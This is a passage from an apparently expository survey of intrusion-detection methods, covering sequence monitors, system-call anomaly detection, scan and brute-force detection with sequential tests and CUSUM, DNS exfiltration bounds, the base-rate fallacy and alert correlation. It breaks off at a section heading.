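### Running a log through "no send after read"

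A state machine can also describe permitted behavior, as Schneider's two-state rule against sending after reading does:

```
                        read
  [no file read yet] ----------> [file read]

   stays here on any              stays here on any
   event except a read            event except a send
```

The diagram does not allow a send from the second state, so the monitor stops the program when it attempts one. STAT's machines, by contrast, raise an alert when a path is complete and ignore anything they do not describe.

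The next log has two programs, and each gets its own copy of the machine.

| Event | Mail program's state | Backup program's state |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Mail program sends a message | no file read yet | no file read yet |
| 2. Backup program reads the payroll | no file read yet | file read |
| 3. Mail program sends a message | no file read yet | file read |
| 4. Mail program reads an address book | file read | file read |
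| 5. 10,000 events that are neither reads nor sends | file read | file read |
| 6. Mail program tries to send a message | stopped | file read |

The monitor stops the mail program at event 6 no matter how long ago it read the address book. It allows event 3 because the mail program has read nothing by then. But if the backup program had passed the payroll to the mail program through shared memory, event 3 could have leaked it. A single state machine for the whole computer would prevent that leak, but it would stop every program from sending once any program had read a file. Designers of AI agents face the same choice when they forbid an agent to send data after reading something private.

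Machines of this kind can enforce only rules that a program breaks at a specific event. They cannot enforce "every opened file must eventually be closed", because a program that has not yet closed a file might still close it.

### Learning the normal sequences

Both kinds of machine require an expert to write down the relevant order. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996), Forrest, Hofmeyr, Somayaji and Longstaff proposed learning the order from records of normal use. They worked with system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file. A program tends to repeat a small number of call sequences. If an attacker takes it over and makes it do something else, some of the sequences should be new.

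The simplest version of the method slides a window of a chosen length, k, along traces of normal runs, one call at a time, and stores every sequence of k calls. It then slides the window along a new trace and counts the sequences that are not in the store.

Take k = 3 and this normal trace:

open, read, read, close, open, write, close

It contains five sequences:

- open, read, read
- read, read, close
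- read, close, open
- close, open, write
- open, write, close

Suppose a new run makes the calls open, read, read, write, close. Its first three-call window, open-read-read, is in the store. The other two, read-read-write and read-write-close, are not, so two of the three windows are mismatches, even though each individual call has appeared in earlier runs.

Another run makes the calls open, read, close, open, write, close. It does the same job as the normal run, but the file is short and needs only one read. Its first window, open-read-close, is not in the store, but the other three are. This mismatch is a false positive, and the remedy is to collect more normal traces. The number needed depends on how varied the program's work is.

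The 1996 version recorded only which calls could follow each call one place later, two places later and so on, which is slightly less information than complete sequences. Forrest and colleagues trained it on sendmail, a widely used mail program, by sending 112 test messages that produced more than 1.5 million system calls. The resulting database had only about 1,500 entries, small enough to consider running the method continuously.

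They then recorded several successful and unsuccessful attacks on sendmail and an attack on a printing program. All of them produced mismatches, ranging from well under 1% to about 5% of the possible number. Mail-forwarding loops, which are faults and not attacks, also produced mismatches. The experiment showed that these attacks changed the order of calls, but because the training messages were artificial, it could not show how often a busy mail server would raise false alerts.

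In 1998 Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji switched to storing complete sequences, now ten calls long. They also counted the positions in which a new sequence differed from the closest stored one, so a sequence with one changed call could be rated less anomalous than one unlike any stored sequence. To study false positives, they also collected normal traces from computers in everyday use.

Warrender, Forrest and Pearlmutter (1999) tested whether more elaborate models of the same traces would work better. They compared four methods on several programs: the plain store of sequences, a version that also treated rare sequences as suspicious, a program that learned prediction rules, and a hidden Markov model, which infers unobserved states behind the calls. The plain method counted mismatches among the latest 20 windows to reduce the effect of isolated mismatches, so it used one window on the calls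 and another on the results.

The hidden Markov model was the most accurate on average but took by far the most computing time to train, and no method was best for every program. Warrender and colleagues concluded that the choice of data mattered more than the choice of model, and that simpler methods were probably sufficient.

One attack in their data consisted of 1,001 print jobs. An old printing program reused its temporary file names after 1,000 jobs, and the attacker exploited this to overwrite a file. The detectors examined each job's trace separately, so they could find the attack if some of the jobs contained unfamiliar calls, but they could not detect it from the number of jobs.

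### Why six calls?

The New Mexico researchers found by experiment that a window of six calls worked well. Tan and Maxion explained this choice in *"Why 6?"* (2002). They focused on minimal foreign sequences, which never occur in the training data although all their shorter parts do.

In the short-file example, open-read-close never occurs in the normal trace, but open-read and read-close both do. The detector therefore finds no mismatch with k = 2, because every pair in the new run also occurs in the normal trace, but with k = 3 it detects open-read-close as a mismatch.

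If the shortest novel sequence in a trace has m calls, every window of fewer than m calls contains only familiar sequences. The mismatch count is then zero, so lowering the alert threshold does not help. A window of k calls, with k at least m, can contain the whole novel sequence in up to k − m + 1 positions. If m is 6, a window of six calls gives one mismatch and a window of ten gives up to five.

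Tan and Maxion tested this on artificial data, in which they inserted novel sequences of two to nine symbols and tried windows of two to fifteen. The detector missed every inserted sequence that was longer than its window. They then found that six calls was the shortest window that detected every attack in the New Mexico traces, because the shortest novel sequence in one attack was six calls long. That minimum depended on one particular attack, so it could not be used to predict the window a new attack would require.

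Longer sequences are more varied, so lengthening the window makes the store grow. It also increases false positives, because harmless runs contain more combinations that the training data happened to lack. These problems are worst when the important events are far apart. If a program reads a secret, makes 1,000 routine calls and then sends a message, a window needs 1,002 calls to include both ends. Schneider's machine needs one bit for the same case, but only because someone has already decided that reads and sends matter.

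An attacker who knows the normal sequences of system calls may be able to carry out an attack using only those sequences, which researchers call mimicry.

### Learned detectors on system logs

Later researchers applied the same idea to the text logs that servers write, and replaced the store of sequences with a neural network. DeepLog, which Du, Li, Zheng and Srikumar published in 2017, first reduces each log line to its type by removing details such as file names and addresses. In its main experiment, a network trained on normal logs uses the last ten types to predict the next one, and DeepLog flags the session if the actual type is not among the nine most likely predictions. Unlike a store that requires exact matches, the network can accept a sequence absent from its training data if it resembles normal ones.

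Du and colleagues trained DeepLog on 4,855 normal sessions from HDFS, a distributed file-storage system. Each session is the series of log lines about one block of data. They tested it on 553,366 normal sessions and 16,838 abnormal ones. It missed 619 of the abnormal sessions and wrongly flagged 833 normal ones, a false-positive rate of about 0.15%. About 95% of its alerts were correct.

That last figure depends on the base rate. Roughly 3% of the test sessions were abnormal, which would be an extremely high rate for attacks. If one session in 10,000 were malicious and the error rates stayed the same, a million sessions would contain 100 attacks. DeepLog would find about 96 of them and raise some 1,500 false alerts. The error rates might well change too, since the abnormal HDFS sessions are storage failures, which nobody was trying to disguise as normal activity.

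The HDFS logs are also a poor test of whether a detector has learned anything about order. In *A Critical Review of Common Log Data Sets* (2024), Landauer, Skopik and Wurzenberger examined six public collections, including HDFS and two sets of supercomputer logs, and found that most of the anomalies did not appear as changes in order. Simple checks, such as those for new event types or unusual event counts, were enough for high detection rates. Le and Zhang (2022) had already found that results for deep-learning detectors depended heavily on how researchers selected the training data. Random selection, for instance, can give a model information from logs later than the ones it is tested on.

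Newer detectors use large language models, but their designers still test them on the same logs. Guan and colleagues, for example, tested LogLLM (2024) on HDFS and three supercomputer logs. A high score on these logs in 2025 or 2026 is therefore little evidence that a model can recognize an attack by the order of its events, unless the researchers also show that simply counting events does worse. A better test would use sessions that contain the same events in different orders, such as a send followed by a read and a read followed by a send. Counting could not distinguish these sessions, but Schneider's two-state machine would classify them all correctly.

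## Counting slow and distributed probes, 1998 to 2013

Some attacks repeat one simple action many times, so the number of events matters much more than their order. In a port scan, for example, an attacker tries to connect to many addresses on a network to find machines that run a vulnerable program. A single failed connection is almost no evidence of an attack, because outdated links and mistyped addresses often cause failures too. A detector therefore has to count failures, and an attacker can try to evade detection by scanning slowly or from many computers.

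### N connections in T seconds

The earliest scan detectors raised an alert when one source made N connections in T seconds. The Network Security Monitor, a research program from 1990, flagged any source that connected to more than 15 different addresses within its window. Snort, an open-source detector first released in 1998, later had a rule with a default threshold of 5 addresses in 60 seconds. *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Jung, Paxson and colleagues, 2004) points out that a scanner can avoid such rules by slowing down, and that the rules also flag harmless programs that visit many addresses, such as search engine crawlers.

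The simplest way to compute the rule is with fixed windows. The detector lists the addresses that each source contacts and empties all the lists every T seconds. A burst that straddles two windows can escape detection, as with the failed logins at 9:04 and 9:06. A sliding window catches such bursts. For each source, the detector stores the N most recently contacted addresses, each with the time of its last contact. When a new connection arrives, the detector updates the list and checks the oldest of the N entries. If that entry is less than T seconds old, the source has reached the limit.

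A sliding window thus needs only N entries per source, but the detector must keep entries for more sources as T grows. With a 60-second window, it can delete a source's entries once the source has been inactive for a minute. On one day that Jung and colleagues examined, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California received 15.6 million connections from 190,928 outside computers. A one-day window would cover all of those connections, while a one-minute window would cover about 11,000 on average.

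Counting contacts over a short window misses slow scans. A source that contacts four new addresses a minute never reaches a limit of five per minute, but it can cover a network of 512 addresses in about two hours. Applying a low limit to a whole day would catch this source, but it would also flag many benign ones. At LBL, 2,811 of the outside computers that Jung and colleagues classified as benign contacted at least four addresses in one day.

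Bro, a network monitor now called Zeek, improved scan detection by counting only the addresses where a connection failed, for common services such as web and mail. Scanners fail often because they do not know which machines run which services. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory blocked any source once its count reached 20 addresses. Its staff reported that attackers usually compromised a machine within hours when the blocking broke down, compared with days or weeks when it worked.

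### Keeping the unusual packets longer

Staniford, Hoagland and McAlerney (2002) designed a detector called Spice to find scans that last for days or weeks. It scores each packet by how rarely similar combinations of addresses and ports (the numbered channels on which programs accept connections) have occurred before, and it keeps the unusual packets longer. For example, a packet to an unused port on an office computer scores higher than one to the main web server.

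Storing only the most unusual connections lets a detector cover a much longer period with the same amount of memory. At LBL's rate of 15.6 million connections a day, a detector with room for a million records would fill up in about an hour and a half. If it stored only the most unusual one in a thousand, it would take 64 days to fill.

Hoagland explained on a mailing list that the system had two levels. A fast program called Spade scored every packet and sent Spice the small share that looked anomalous. Spice could then spend more time looking for connections among them. It grouped the packets by simulated annealing, which repeatedly makes small random changes to a grouping and mostly keeps those that improve it. A group could include packets from several sources, so Spice could in principle reconstruct a scan in which each computer sent only a few probes.

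Hoagland also argued that slow scans deserve more attention than common ones. Someone who takes the extra time to scan slowly probably has a reason, whereas a defender learns little from the ten-thousandth scan by the Code Red worm.

The evidence that this worked in practice is thin. Kettler (2005) wrote in *Detecting slow portscans with snort* that Spade was the only detector he had used with decent success against scans slower than one probe a day, but that it had fallen into disrepair. Jung and colleagues considered Spice much more complex than their own method and said it needed a lot of processing. Unusual traffic is also often harmless. They noted that a related detector, by Leckie and Kotagiri, could easily flag a legitimate user for connecting to a personal computer that few others visited.

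### Why four failures are enough

Bro's limit of 20 ignores successful connections, although a source with 20 failures and 500 successes is probably not scanning. Jung and colleagues used both successes and failures in Threshold Random Walk, their version of the sequential test that the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. A sequential test adds up the evidence after each event and stops once the evidence is strong enough.

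The entity is one outside computer, and each event is its first attempt to connect to a new address on the network. The test compares the hypotheses that the computer is benign and that it is a scanner. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.8 if the computer is benign and 0.2 if it is a scanner. The test assumes that the outcomes are independent.

After each attempt, the detector updates a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the outcomes so far if the computer is a scanner divided by their probability if it is benign. The ratio starts at 1. An attempt fails with probability 0.8 for a scanner and 0.2 for a benign computer, so each failure multiplies the ratio by 4 and each success divides it by 4.

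The detector then needs an upper threshold, A, at which it raises an alert. Every series of outcomes that ends at A is at least A times as likely to come from a scanner as from a benign computer. Adding up all such series gives

share of scanners flagged ≥ A × share of benign computers flagged

Suppose the operator wants to flag 99% of scanners and at most 1% of benign computers. Wald's rule sets the upper threshold A to the ratio of these targets, 0.99/0.01 = 99. Since the share of scanners flagged cannot exceed 1, the detector then flags at most 1/99, or about 1.01%, of benign computers. Similar reasoning gives a lower threshold of 0.01/0.99 = 1/99, at which the detector classifies the computer as benign.

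Three failures in a row raise the ratio to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, which is not enough. A fourth raises it to 256, which is above 99, so the detector raises an alert. A success along the way cancels one failure:

| Attempt | Outcome | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | failure | 4 |
| 2 | failure | 16 |
| 3 | success | 4 |
| 4 | failure | 16 |
| 5 | failure | 64 |
| 6 | failure | 256 (alert) |

In other words, the test ends when failures outnumber successes by four, or successes outnumber failures by four. Because 256 is well above the required 99, the error rates are lower than the targets. If the assumptions hold, a benign computer reaches a surplus of four failures first with probability 1/257, or about 0.4%. A scanner needs 6.6 attempts on average. (Jung and colleagues give 5.4, from an approximation that ignores the overshoot.)

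The calculation does not use time, so a scanner gains nothing by waiting between attempts. But the detector has to store the ratio and the list of contacted addresses for every computer it has not yet classified. Jung and colleagues warn that a flood of connections from forged addresses could fill this memory.

They tested the method on a day of traffic from LBL, which had 131,836 addresses, and a day from the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) in Berkeley, which had 512. Among outside computers that contacted at least four addresses, the method flagged 13,900 at LBL, of which 33 were benign, and 286 at ICSI, all of them hostile or suspect. At each site, it missed fewer than 3% of these computers that were hostile or suspect.

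The comparison with Bro and Snort at LBL excluded worms and connections to ports that the laboratory's firewall blocked, because Bro did not check those for scanning. It also excluded three benign computers that had only been replying to machines inside LBL.

| Detector | Scanners flagged, out of 813 | Benign computers flagged, out of 2,811 | Average addresses contacted before the alert |
|---|---|---|---|
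| Threshold Random Walk | 780 | 30 | 4.1 |
| Bro (20 addresses) | 121 | 0 | 21.4 |
| Snort (5 addresses in 60 seconds) | 91 | 57 | 14.1 |

The first column of results makes the new method look better than it is. Bro had identified only 121 of the 813 scanners. Jung and colleagues labelled the other 692 as scanners because at least 80% of the addresses they tried had failed, which is almost the same property that Threshold Random Walk measures. They acknowledged that this argument was "nearly circular", though they also found that the suspects' behavior resembled that of known attackers. The gain in speed is more convincing, because the method flagged every scanner that Bro had found, after about 4 addresses instead of 21.

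Of the 30 benign computers that the detector flagged, 29 were web crawlers or proxies that relay requests for many users. A crawler does scan the network, so a detector that looks only at connections cannot distinguish it from an attacker. The larger number of correct alerts was also a problem, because LBL's blocking system could not handle thousands of new blocks a day. Most of the newly detected sources were probably worms that the laboratory could ignore.

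A scanner that mixes its probes with enough successful connections can keep the ratio low. The method also evaluates each outside computer separately, so it misses a scan divided among many computers. In the simulation, once the detector classified a computer as benign, it ignored all later connections from it. That may be acceptable for a visitor on a single day, but not for an employee's account, which can be used legitimately for years before someone misuses it.

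### Detecting when an account changes

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, suits accounts of this kind. The British statistician E. S. Page published it in 1954 for monitoring factory production. The detector stores one number, S, and updates it after each observation:

S = max(0, S + x − k)

In the example of the thief who takes 20 MB a day, x is the day's transfers measured in standard deviations above the normal average. On a normal day of 30 MB, x is 0, and on a day of 50 MB it is 1. The detector subtracts an allowance, k, of 0.5 every day and raises an alert when S exceeds 5.

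| Day | Transfers | x | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 MB | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 50 MB | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 70 MB | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 40 MB | 0.5 | 2 |
| 5 | 60 MB | 1.5 | 3 |
| 6 | 30 MB | 0 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 80 MB | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 8 | 60 MB | 1.5 | 5.5 (alert) |

No day in the table reaches the daily alert's 90 MB threshold. But the theft raises the average of x − k from −0.5 to +0.5, so S tends to rise instead of repeatedly falling back to zero.

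CUSUM is closely related to the sequential test. If transfers follow a bell curve and the theft raises their average by one standard deviation, x − 0.5 is exactly the logarithm of the day's likelihood ratio. Adding these logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the ratios, as Threshold Random Walk does. Unlike the sequential test, CUSUM never lets its total fall below zero, so years of honest days can't build up a negative total that a thief could later exploit, and the test never ends with a final verdict of "benign". The likelihood ratio also explains the usual advice to set k to half the increase one wants to detect.

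The statistician David Siegmund found a good approximation for the average number of days until an alert:

(e^(−2db) + 2db − 1) / (2d²)

Here d is the average of x − k, and b is the threshold plus 1.166. The formula gives an average of 10.3 days to an alert for the account with the theft (d = 0.5) and 938 days for an honest account (d = −0.5). Standard tables give about 10.4 and 930. A company with 10,000 honest accounts would therefore get about 11 false alerts a day, or more than 300 a month. The single check of the 30-day total produced only about 14 a month, but it detected the theft at the end of the month instead of after about ten days.

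Raising the threshold from 5 to 8 makes the comparison fairer. The average time to a false alert then rises to about 19,000 days per account, or 16 false alerts a month across the company. With roughly the same number of false alerts, CUSUM detects the theft in about 16 days, which is about half the time, after the thief has taken about 330 MB instead of 600 MB.

These settings do not help much against a thief who takes only 2 MB a day, a tenth of a standard deviation. That is less than the allowance, so S still tends to fall. With the threshold at 5, an alert takes about 415 days on average, which is less than half the time for an honest account but far too long to be useful. A detector tuned for this smaller theft would need a k of 0.05 and a threshold of about 19 to keep the original false-alert rate, and it would still take about 230 days on average to raise an alert.

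As with the monthly total, busy weeks would cause more false alerts than these figures suggest, so an operator needs to measure how much real activity varies before choosing a threshold.

### Password guesses from many computers

Two researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, and ICSI used LBL's records to make such measurements for SSH, a program for logging in to other computers over an encrypted connection. SSH servers often run software that blocks an address after several failed logins. *Low, slow, distributed SSH username brute forcing* (Haugsness, October 2008) described an attack that stayed below such limits. A server had received 216 login attempts in 32 hours, 138 of them from unique addresses. The attacking computers worked through usernames in alphabetical order, starting at "aaa", so they were clearly sharing one list.

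A count for the whole site may reveal this even though a count per address cannot. In *Detecting Stealthy, Distributed SSH Brute-Forcing*, Javed and Paxson (2013) therefore treated LBL's entire network as one entity. Their logs from 2005 to 2012 covered 2,243 servers, 4,364 valid users and 12.9 million login attempts. They kept only login types open to password guessing. They removed 7,476 computers that had failed at least 20 times on one server within an hour without succeeding, since a simple limit could catch those.

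Javed and Paxson divided the remaining logins into batches of 100 and counted the failures in each. Failure counts are easier to compare between batches than between hours or days, because every batch has the same number of logins. Two failures among four logins at night could be chance, while 25 among 50 would be striking, although the failure rate is the same. A fast attack also fills batches sooner.

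A normal batch had 7 failures on average, with a standard deviation of 4.24. If every login had an independent 7% chance of failing, the standard deviation would be about 2.6. The real figure is higher because people differ in how often they mistype, and because someone who has forgotten a password fails several times in a row. Javed and Paxson used the beta-binomial distribution, which allows for this extra variation, to calculate how often CUSUM would raise false alerts.

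Javed and Paxson wanted to detect an increase of 10 failures per batch, so they set k to 5 and the threshold to 20. They calculated that these settings would produce one false alert per 3,720 batches. At the laboratory's rate of about five batches a day, that is one every two years, or about four over the whole period. They instead give two a year and 16 in total, which does not fit their own figures. When they ran the detector on logs from which they had removed the apparent attackers, it raised 12 alerts.

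With these settings, an attack of the chosen size sets off the detector after about five batches, or 50 guesses. Javed and Paxson say the design limits an undetected attacker to about 45 guesses a day. The limit for a steady attack is lower, about 25 guesses a day, because S tends to rise whenever the excess averages more than 5 per batch.

CUSUM shows that someone is attacking but not which computers are taking part. Javed and Paxson first checked whether the alert remained after they removed the computer with the most failures. In about three quarters of cases it did not, so they discarded those as attacks by a single source. They then set aside logins from computers that had previously succeeded with the same username or one that differed by a single character. Finally, they searched the remaining computers by hand for groups that tried the same servers or usernames.

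The detector found 99 periods of apparently coordinated attack in eight years, nine of which were false alerts. The other 90 belonged to 35 campaigns involving 9,306 computers. Two campaigns broke in, and as far as Javed and Paxson could tell, one of these break-ins had escaped LBL's notice. Javed and Paxson wrongly classified 37 harmless computers as attackers. Nobody knows how many campaigns the detector missed, because LBL had no independent record of them.

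Limits on failed logins per server would have missed all 35 campaigns. But many of the attacking computers tried a large number of servers, so the laboratory could have found them by counting each source's attempts across its whole network. Only a few campaigns were too slow for this count to detect. One of these, in September 2008, used 88 computers that averaged nine attempts an hour each against a total of 12 servers. They tried six usernames, all valid at LBL, so the attackers evidently knew something about the laboratory.

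Another slow campaign, in late 2009, involved 1,734 computers and also reached two decoy servers in Norway. The attack sped up, slowed down and paused in much the same pattern at both places. The decoys' records came from *The Hail Mary Cloud And The Lessons Learned* (Hansteen, 2013), which describes a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) that guessed SSH passwords at a low rate for several years. Comparing logs between sites can therefore link computers that look unrelated at any one site.

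Ghiëtte, Griffioen and Doerr suggest in *Fingerprinting Tooling used for SSH Compromisation Attempts* that traces of password-guessing software can also link the computers used in an attack, because an attacker will probably install the same software on all of them.

### How much data can DNS queries carry?

When data leaves a company's network slowly, the amount of data each event could carry can be more informative than the number of events. Data can leave this way through DNS, the system that finds the network address for a name such as example.com. When a computer looks up a name, the company's DNS server passes the query to the server responsible for that domain. If a thief controls that server, a hijacked computer can send him data hidden in the names it looks up. A single query can look entirely normal, and most companies cannot block DNS without cutting off internet access.

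In *Practical Comprehensive Bounds on Surreptitious Communication Over DNS*, Paxson, Christodorescu and colleagues (2013) first looked for ways to recognize data hidden in DNS queries, but found that ordinary queries were too varied. On one day at LBL, more than 76,000 queries contained names longer than 100 characters, and harmless services such as antivirus software often sent strings that looked random. So they calculated the most data that one computer's queries to one domain could carry in a day, however the sender had encoded it.

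They did this with lossless compression, which allows the original to be recovered exactly, so each compressed file can stand for only one series of queries. Suppose a day's queries compress to 4,096 bytes. There are only about 2^32,768 different files of up to that size. A sender whose queries must compress to 4,096 bytes or less can therefore choose among at most that many messages, which conveys no more than about 4,096 bytes. The actual amount is usually much smaller, since most queries contain no message.

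A thief can also hide data in the times between queries and in the type of record requested. Paxson and colleagues compressed names, times and types separately and added the results. For times, they assumed that network delays would prevent the thief from distinguishing differences smaller than 10 milliseconds.

Any lossless compression method gives a valid limit, so they tried several and kept the smallest result. One method replaces each repeated name with a number and adds a list of the names. This works well when a computer looks up the same few names repeatedly.

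Compressing every series would take too long, so a simpler formula first removes the ones that cannot reach the threshold. For names, it adds the total length of the distinct names, C, to the information in the order of the lookups:

limit in bytes = C + L × log₂(D)/8

L is the number of lookups and D is the number of distinct names. If a computer makes 1,000 lookups of 16 distinct names with a total length of 300 bytes, the limit is 300 + 1,000 × 4/8 = 800 bytes. Similar formulas cover times and types. If the sum is below the threshold, the detector can skip the series without missing a transfer above the threshold.

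In a test, the researchers sent a compressed file of 99,438 bytes through Iodine, a program that tunnels traffic through DNS. The measured limit was 11% above the file's size, mostly because of the tunnel's overhead. They also wrote programs that hid data in repeated names, times or query types, and the limits for these were 5% to 11% too high.

They then analyzed 230 billion real lookups from several networks. At three sites where they could tell individual computers apart, an analyst had to examine any domain that might have received more than 4 kB from one computer in a day, unless the analyst had already approved it. In a typical week, this left 2.0 new domains to examine at an industrial laboratory, 1.1 at LBL and 0.15 at a supercomputer center. An alert based on the total length of the names alone would have produced about 200 times as many.

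Over several years, the method flagged 833 domains at these three sites. Only two were confirmed tunnels, and LBL staff had set up both to get free internet access at Wi-Fi hotspots. The researchers could not explain another 41. They found 57 more tunnels in a large collection of DNS records from internet providers and other organizations. Most of these were used to evade censorship or to provide free Wi-Fi, and the purpose of five remained unknown. The study shows that the method can find tunnels with a manageable amount of work, but it did not confirm any data theft.

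The threshold resembles a leakage budget, except that exceeding it leads to an investigation and does not stop the queries. At just under 4 kB a day, one computer could send one domain about 1.5 MB a year without reaching the threshold. That is very little for someone stealing a customer database, but a day's allowance could hold many passwords or encryption keys. Reducing the threshold to 256 bytes would have increased the analysts' work at the industrial laboratory about fiftyfold.

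The limit also applies separately to each pair of computer and domain. Paxson and colleagues acknowledged that data spread over many domains and many computers could be extremely hard to detect. They suggested measuring all of a computer's DNS traffic together, after removing the largest harmless domains. The list of approved domains is another weak point, because an attacker may later take over a domain on it.

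Since 2013, companies have also found it harder to see every query. The method assumes that computers use the company's own DNS server, but a 2018 internet standard lets programs send DNS queries inside encrypted web connections. To keep the guarantee, a company has to block or decrypt those connections.

Ordinary web traffic is a much harder case. An employee may legitimately upload many megabytes a day, most of it photographs and documents that hardly compress further, so the calculated limit would be too high to be useful. In 2026, software for these channels still mainly compares each person's activity with their own past activity or with other people's, as Microsoft's insider-risk software does.

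## Joining alerts and log events into scenarios, from 1999

Detectors like those in the previous sections can produce more alerts than a security team can investigate, and most of them may be false. Axelsson (1999) showed in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that even an excellent detector can produce mostly false alerts, because attacks are such a tiny share of all activity.

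His example is a small office with a couple of dozen users, whose computers write about a million audit records a day. He assumes two attempted intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. That makes 20 malicious records, a base rate of 1 in 50,000. A detector that flags all 20 and wrongly flags only one harmless record in 100,000 would raise about 10 false alerts a day alongside the 20 correct ones, so a third of its alerts would be false.

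If b is the base rate, d the share of malicious records that the detector flags and f the share of harmless records that it flags, Bayes' theorem gives the share of alerts that are correct:

b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

| Harmless records flagged | False alerts a day | Correct alerts if d is 100% | Correct alerts if d is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 95% | 93% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 67% | 58% |
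| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 17% | 12% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 2% | 1.4% |

The false-positive rate matters far more here than the detection rate. A day without alerts adds little reassurance, since 99.998% of the records are harmless before any detector runs.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), a later version of his paper, Axelsson asked how many false alerts a person would tolerate. Nobody had tested this for intrusion detection, so he relied on research about operators in power stations, paper mills and large ships. He concluded that most people would have lost faith in a system by the time half its alerts were false. He also assumed a rate of two intrusions a day, because reliable figures were hard to find.

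Combining evidence can help a lot, depending on how independent the pieces are. Suppose two detectors each flag 90% of malicious records and 1 in 1,000 harmless ones, and about 2% of each detector's alerts are correct. If their errors are independent, both flag only one harmless record in a million, and 94% of the records flagged by both are malicious. But the same unusual software may well trigger both. If one detector also flags a tenth of the harmless records that the other flags, the malicious share of records flagged by both falls to 14%.

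Judging larger units, such as accounts, also raises the base rate. If both intruders in Axelsson's office use employees' accounts, about one account in 12 is malicious on a given day. But each account produces about 42,000 records a day, so a detector that wrongly flags one record in 100,000, with its errors spread evenly, will raise a false alert on about a third of the honest accounts every day. The detector therefore has to use the relationships between records as well as group them by account.

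The researchers who began building alert-correlation programs around 2000 said they did so because administrators could not keep up with the number of alerts. Navarro and colleagues found 181 publications describing 119 methods for detecting multi-step attacks, and many of these methods take alerts as input.

### Merging alerts that resemble each other

Valdes and Skinner, in *Probabilistic Alert Correlation* (2001), merged alerts with similar contents. They worked at SRI, where NIDES had earlier combined many small deviations in a user's behavior. Their program keeps a list of groups of related alerts, and handles each new alert in five steps:

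1. It finds the fields that the alert shares with each group, such as the source address, the targets, the ports, the type of attack and the time.
2. It gives every shared field a similarity between 0 and 1. Two addresses in the same part of a network, for example, get a high score even if they differ.
3. It rejects a group if any field falls below a minimum set for that field.
4. It averages the similarities, weighting each field by how strongly it would expect a match if the alerts were related.
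5. It adds the alert to the most similar group if the average is high enough. Otherwise it starts a new group.

The weights depend on the situation. A scanner moves from one target to the next, so the program puts little weight on a change of target. It also puts little weight on the source address in attacks that usually forge it.

Suppose a port scan arrives three hours after a similar one, from a neighbouring address and against a different computer. The weights and most of the similarities below are invented, but the program does reduce the time similarity to 0.5 after an hour.

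| Field | Similarity | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source address | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| Target address | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Ports | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Type of attack | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Time | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 |

The products add up to 2.67 and the weights to 3.1, so the overall similarity is 0.86. With equal weights it would be 0.66, and the two scans would not be joined at a threshold of 0.8.

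An operator can change the minimums so that the same program joins repeated alerts from one detector, reports of one incident from several detectors, or different stages of an attack. When it joins stages, the program allows the type of attack to change from one alert to the next. It also considers their order, since a break-in is more likely to follow a scan than to precede one. If an alert suggests that an attacker has taken over an internal computer, the program adds that computer to the attacker's possible sources.

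Valdes and Skinner tested the program on three weeks of live traffic. One detector examined more than 200,000 sessions and raised 4,439 alerts, which the program reduced to 604 groups. One group joined ten small scans of 11 computers, made from two neighbouring addresses over nearly six days. An analyst could easily have overlooked any one of these scans.

They also simulated an attack on a web shop, in which an intruder scanned the site, stole a password file and took over two computers in turn. The detectors produced more than 1,000 alerts in about 15 minutes, mostly about permitted file transfers. Joining repeated alerts cut these to about 60, and the last stage of merging put the main steps of the attack into one report.

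The live figures amount to an 86% reduction, although Valdes and Skinner's summary gives only one-half to two-thirds for live use. They didn't measure how often the program joined unrelated alerts or separated related ones. Merging also groups false alerts without identifying them as false. If a thousand alerts about permitted file transfers become a few groups, the analyst saves time but still has to work out that they are harmless.

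### Matching results to requirements

Two steps of an attack may have almost nothing in common except that one makes the other possible. At North Carolina State University, Cui, Peng Ning and Douglas Reeves developed a method for finding such pairs, which Cui implemented in *A Toolkit for Intrusion Alerts Correlation Based on Prerequisites and Consequences* (2002). For each type of alert, an expert writes down what the attack needs to succeed and what it may achieve. The program links two alerts if a possible result of the earlier one meets a requirement of the later one.

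Cui's main example is an attack on sadmind, a remote administration service. Each row of the table concerns the same computer.

| Alert | What the attack needs | What it may achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Sweep of network addresses | nothing | knowledge that the computer exists |
| Probe of the service | the computer exists | knowledge that the service is vulnerable |
| Attack on the service | the computer exists and the service is vulnerable | administrator access |
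| Traffic from a flooding program | administrator access | use of the computer to flood others |

The probe prepares for the attack on the service because its results include "the service is vulnerable", which the attack requires. The program writes each condition as a line of text, so a database query can find all the matches. Each line includes the computer's address, which keeps a probe of one computer from matching an attack on another.

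Cui's program needs descriptions only of the individual steps of an attack, whereas the state machines of the 1990s needed a description of the whole attack. The program can therefore link steps in combinations that nobody has described.

Cui made the matching deliberately loose. The program links two attacks if one condition matches, even if the later attack has other requirements, because a detector may have missed a step or the attacker may have learned something by talking to an employee. The program also uses an attack's possible results, since a network detector often cannot determine whether the attack worked. It may therefore link a failed probe to an unrelated attack on the same computer.

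She tested the program on recorded attacks that the US defense research agency DARPA had published for evaluating detectors. In one experiment, 95.23% of the alerts were false. After she discarded every alert that the program had not linked to another, 6.82% of the remaining ones were false. But the recordings came with a description of the attacks, and she used a knowledge base specific to them, so the experiment doesn't show how well the program would do on a network whose attacks are unknown.

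Discarding unlinked alerts can also remove correct ones. At least 90% of the links were right in every test, but in the worst case the program correctly linked only 62.5% of the related alerts. All the alerts it missed concerned telnet, a program for remote logins. Cui treated them as a special case and considered the results highly accurate otherwise, but a remote login is the sort of ordinary action that an intruder with a stolen password would use.

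### Measuring the gap between two alerts

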